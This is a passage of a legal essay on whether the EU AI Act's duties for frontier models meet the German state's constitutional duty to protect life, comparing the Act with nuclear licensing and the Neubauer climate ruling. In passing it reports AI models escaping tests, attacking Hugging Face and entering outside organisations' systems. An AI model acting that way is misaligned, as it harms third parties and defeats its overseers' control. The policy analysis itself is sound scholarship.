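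Article 55 requires these companies to test their models with methods that reflect the state of the art, including deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack.

The article does not specify how much risk may remain afterwards. Under the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, developers decide this first. A company that signs the safety chapter writes down its own criteria for acceptable risk and justifies them to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. It also commits not to proceed with a model that fails the criteria.

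Suppose one company decides that its model must not help a layperson with a dangerous pathogen any more than a search engine would. Another accepts a more helpful model as long as its filters stop nearly all such requests. Both could comply with the Code, although the second company's customers and neighbours would bear more risk. Klaus calls this kind of arrangement regulated self-regulation.

The Code is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, but Meta did not (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A company that does not sign must still comply with *Article 55, EU AI Act*, and unless it follows a recognised European standard, it must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

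### The first months of enforcement

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, require corrections and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

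In late August the AI Office sent its first requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, independent testing and how they monitor use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* adds that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. If the answers are not good enough, the AI Office can do its own evaluation of the model.

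In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic over a model that had got into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

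German authorities have only a small part in this. National authorities supervise AI systems built on a model, such as software that a German firm sells to hospitals, while the AI Office supervises the model itself and any system the model's developer builds on it, such as a chatbot. A 2025 draft of Germany's implementing law named the Federal Network Agency (*Bundesnetzagentur*), which also regulates electricity and telephone networks, as the main national authority, but the agency cannot stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

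### How this differs from a nuclear licence

The table compares the Act with section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act, as the courts have applied it.

| Question | Nuclear plant | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|
| When does the state decide? | Before anyone builds or runs the plant | It need not decide at all, but may intervene later |
| Who must show that it is safe? | The applicant | The developer assesses its own model and must document this |
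| What standard applies? | Harm must be practically excluded by the state of science and technology | The developer must assess and mitigate systemic risks |
| Who first decides how much risk is acceptable? | The licensing authority | The developer, if it follows the Code |
| What if an important fact is unknown? | The authority must refuse the licence | The developer may release the model if it judges the risk acceptable |

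Recital 111 of the AI Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, accepts that a model's full capabilities "could be better understood after its placing on the market". Under section 7, this incomplete understanding would be a reason to refuse a licence.

The two laws also use technical standards differently. Article 55 requires state-of-the-art tests, so a developer must use the best tests that exist. This resembles the middle of the three German standards that the Court compared in Kalkar. Suppose researchers show that no existing test can reveal whether a model has a hidden dangerous ability. A reactor with an equivalent gap in its safety case could not get a licence until somebody closed the gap, but Article 55 does not clearly stop the developer from running the best available test, recording its limits and releasing the model.

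There are good reasons for some of this. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but nobody can foresee everything people will try with a general-purpose model. Releasing a model to a few customers may reveal problems that no laboratory test would find, and the company can switch it off if it has kept the weights to itself. Developers also release new models every few months, whereas the Kalkar reactor took more than twelve years from its first licence to completion. If AI licensing took as long, models would be obsolete by the time they were approved.

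These reasons support a faster procedure, but they do not justify letting the developer be the first to decide how much risk other people must accept. That decision concerns their lives, and the developer earns money from the release. A public authority could set the level of risk and still leave the testing to the developer.

The comparison with nuclear law shows that lawmakers can put the burden on the operator of a dangerous activity. It does not prove a breach of the Basic Law, because the nuclear standard comes from a statute.

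### Is there a counterpart to climate neutrality?

The first part of the Court's test is whether the state has taken any measures at all. It plainly has, so a complaint on this ground would fail.

EU law also limits what the Federal Constitutional Court can review. Where EU law leaves Germany no leeway, the Court does not normally apply the fundamental rights of the Basic Law. It could review the climate act in Neubauer because, as it noted, EU law had not fully determined the act's content. A complaint about AI would therefore have to focus on what Germany could still do itself, such as preparing hospitals or pressing for better EU rules, though the overall level of protection depends mostly on the AI Act.

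The state also breaches its duty to protect if its measures are manifestly unsuitable or completely inadequate. In Neubauer, a strategy had to aim for climate neutrality to be suitable. A complainant about AI would have a much stronger case if a court could derive a similar goal from the danger itself rather than from politics.

The most obvious candidate is human control. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in Dublin in October 2026 that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Any sensible strategy against loss of control must aim to keep control. But this goal does nothing against misuse, since a model that helps a terrorist is doing what a human wants. Control is also much harder to check than carbon dioxide emissions. A company can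 say that it has control because an employee can shut the system down, but that is of little use if the company takes a week to trace an attack to its own agents, as happened in July.

The yearly risks of an irreversible AI catastrophe add up, much as carbon dioxide does in the atmosphere. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 per cent every year, the total would reach about 40 per cent within 50 years and 63 per cent within a century. If the yearly chance instead started at 1 per cent and halved every year, the total would always stay below 2 per cent. These figures are invented, but the difference between the two cases does not depend on the exact starting point. A strategy that holds the yearly risk steady only postpones the catastrophe, so a suitable one has to keep reducing the risk, even as models become more capable.

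This is a good argument, and it could give a court a goal without requiring it to choose the means. Its weakness is that it applies to every irreversible danger. A constant risk of one in a billion per year also adds up, but so slowly that nobody would call a law unsuitable for tolerating it. The court would therefore need at least a rough estimate of the yearly risk, and experts disagree widely about that. It could still ask whether the law requires protection to increase as models become more capable. Under the Code, companies must reassess risks after serious incidents and add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable, so the present rules would probably meet this test.

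The third candidate, that protection must come before any irreversible step, is the most practical. Neubauer supports it, because the Court held that adaptation alone would be completely inadequate. A law on AI that only punished companies, compensated victims or recalled models after a disaster would have the same defect. Recalling a model achieves little once its weights are public, and it cannot stop a pathogen that is already spreading.

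The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce risks before a catastrophe, but it may start too late. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from a professional association for privacy and AI governance, the Act does not apply to models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, did so during a test.

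Lawyers disagree about how far this exemption goes. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission says the duties apply from the start of a model's large training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher in Brussels, says in the same article that opinions still differ on what the AI Office may do about a model that its developer is only testing. In The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, argue that current rules do not cover the testing phase. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replies there that the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a company loses control in a way that affects the internal market.

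If the Commission is right that the Act's duties apply throughout a model's life, the Act meets this third requirement. Regnier's narrower formula is less reassuring because it seems to allow enforcement only after the company has lost control. If the members of parliament are right, the duties do not cover the stage at which the best-documented losses of control have happened. A German court would still hesitate to call the protection manifestly unsuitable, because criminal law and cybersecurity rules also apply to a company whose model breaks into someone's computers during a test. The Court of Justice of the European Union, which has the final say on what the Act means, may have to decide which reading is correct.

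### What would show that protection falls significantly short

The last part of the test gives a complainant the best chance but requires the most evidence. The complainant has to identify the standard that the protection fails to meet. Practical exclusion would be the most useful standard, but the Court did not apply it to the climate. Without an agreed level of safety, the complainant would do better to compare the Act's requirements with what actually happens.

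Some of this evidence already exists. Soares writes that OpenAI's models escaped from a test in May 2026 and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and that OpenAI failed to file the report the Act required. In September, Google announced that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a security test. Together with the cases at OpenAI and Anthropic, this makes it hard to blame such incidents on one careless firm.

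Most of these incidents became public before the Commission had had much time to use its new powers, so they are weak evidence of how well enforcement works. They are better evidence about the duties themselves, which had applied to the companies for months. A missed report mainly shows that a company broke the rules. It would be evidence against the law if companies kept missing reports without consequences.

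The AI Office has around 125 employees, which Benifei considers far too few. Courts rarely tell a government how many officials to hire, but the Court held in the second abortion ruling that the parts of a concept of protection must work together, and a duty to assess risks protects few people if no one can check the assessments. A regulator would also find it difficult to judge a model it cannot examine, and The New Indian Express reports that the EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after the United States issued export control orders.

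A complainant would have a much stronger case if they could show that a company had released a model that failed the company's own criteria, or that independent testers could regularly get around the safeguards of models already on sale. The strongest evidence would be a case in which the AI Office had serious and substantiated concerns about a model but could not keep it off the market.

Liability law might fill part of the gap, since a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. But the EU shelved its plans for special rules on AI liability. Gori points out that under the general directive on defective products, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. It is unclear whether a developer could use this defence if its own model broke out of a test.

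In Neubauer, the Court excused a predicted shortfall because the government could still correct it before 2030. The government would surely make the same argument about AI, and it would be right about many defects, since the AI Office can hire more staff and demand missing reports. The argument is weaker for irreversible harm. If Germany emits too much carbon dioxide in 2027, it can cut more in 2028 and still meet the target, but better rules in 2028 cannot undo deaths from a contagious disease that somebody released in 2027 with a model's help. A court that took this difference seriously would ask whether lawmakers can correct the weakness before the harm occurs, which nobody can promise when the date of the harm is unknown.

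On the evidence available in late 2026, the Court would still probably find no breach. The duties cover the right dangers, the formal powers are substantial, and the most serious failures so far have not killed anyone.

### The government's defence and the best reply

The government could argue that the legislature has broad leeway, especially where experts disagree, and must also consider developers' freedom and the people who benefit from AI. It could add that the enforcement powers are only a few months old. In 1993 the Court allowed parliament to try out its abortion law, and the same approach is arguably appropriate for the AI Act.

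The German state's strongest argument is that it acted through the EU. The Commission can threaten a company with the loss of 27 national markets, while a German ban would affect only one. Acting through the EU also resembles the international action that the Court asked for in Neubauer, and a binding European law with large fines is much more serious than most treaties. Regnier calls the rules "fully fit for purpose".

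That defence is good enough for the law as the EU passed it, but the duty to revise concerns whether lawmakers have responded to what they have learned since. The EU amended the Act in 2026, but Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) dates the amending regulation to 8 July, days before the attack on Hugging Face. The amended Act's provision on scope still refers to companies that place general-purpose models on the market. A government that relied on this amendment would be relying on a decision made before the most important evidence was available.

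The Bundestag cannot rewrite an EU regulation, so the duty to revise would have to take another form. Germany has a vote in the Council, where member state governments decide on EU laws, and could press for a clear rule on testing and more staff at the AI Office. It can also act at home where EU law leaves it room, for example by planning for an attack on the water supply. No German court has yet held that the duty to revise requires Germany to seek changes to EU law. Such a requirement would follow fairly naturally from Neubauer, where the Court adapted the duty to protect to what Germany could do.

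The duty to seek international agreement points to a second task. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature. The EU, the United States, Britain and Japan are among the signatories. Woll reports that by late 2025 none of them had ratified the convention, which needs five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members, to enter into force. It has no sanctions and mostly leaves out research, but it covers tests that could interfere with human rights. Its wording on such tests is therefore clearer than that of the AI Act, under which their coverage is disputed.

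A convention without sanctions would not have stopped the July attack, and Germany cannot make the United States or China agree to anything stronger. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has proposed talks with the leading developers about the pace of AI development, but President Trump firmly opposes regulating the industry. The duty to protect life still requires Germany to try, whether or not it succeeds. The Federal Constitutional Court would probably accept almost any serious attempt, so this argument is most useful against a government that has seen the warnings and made no attempt.
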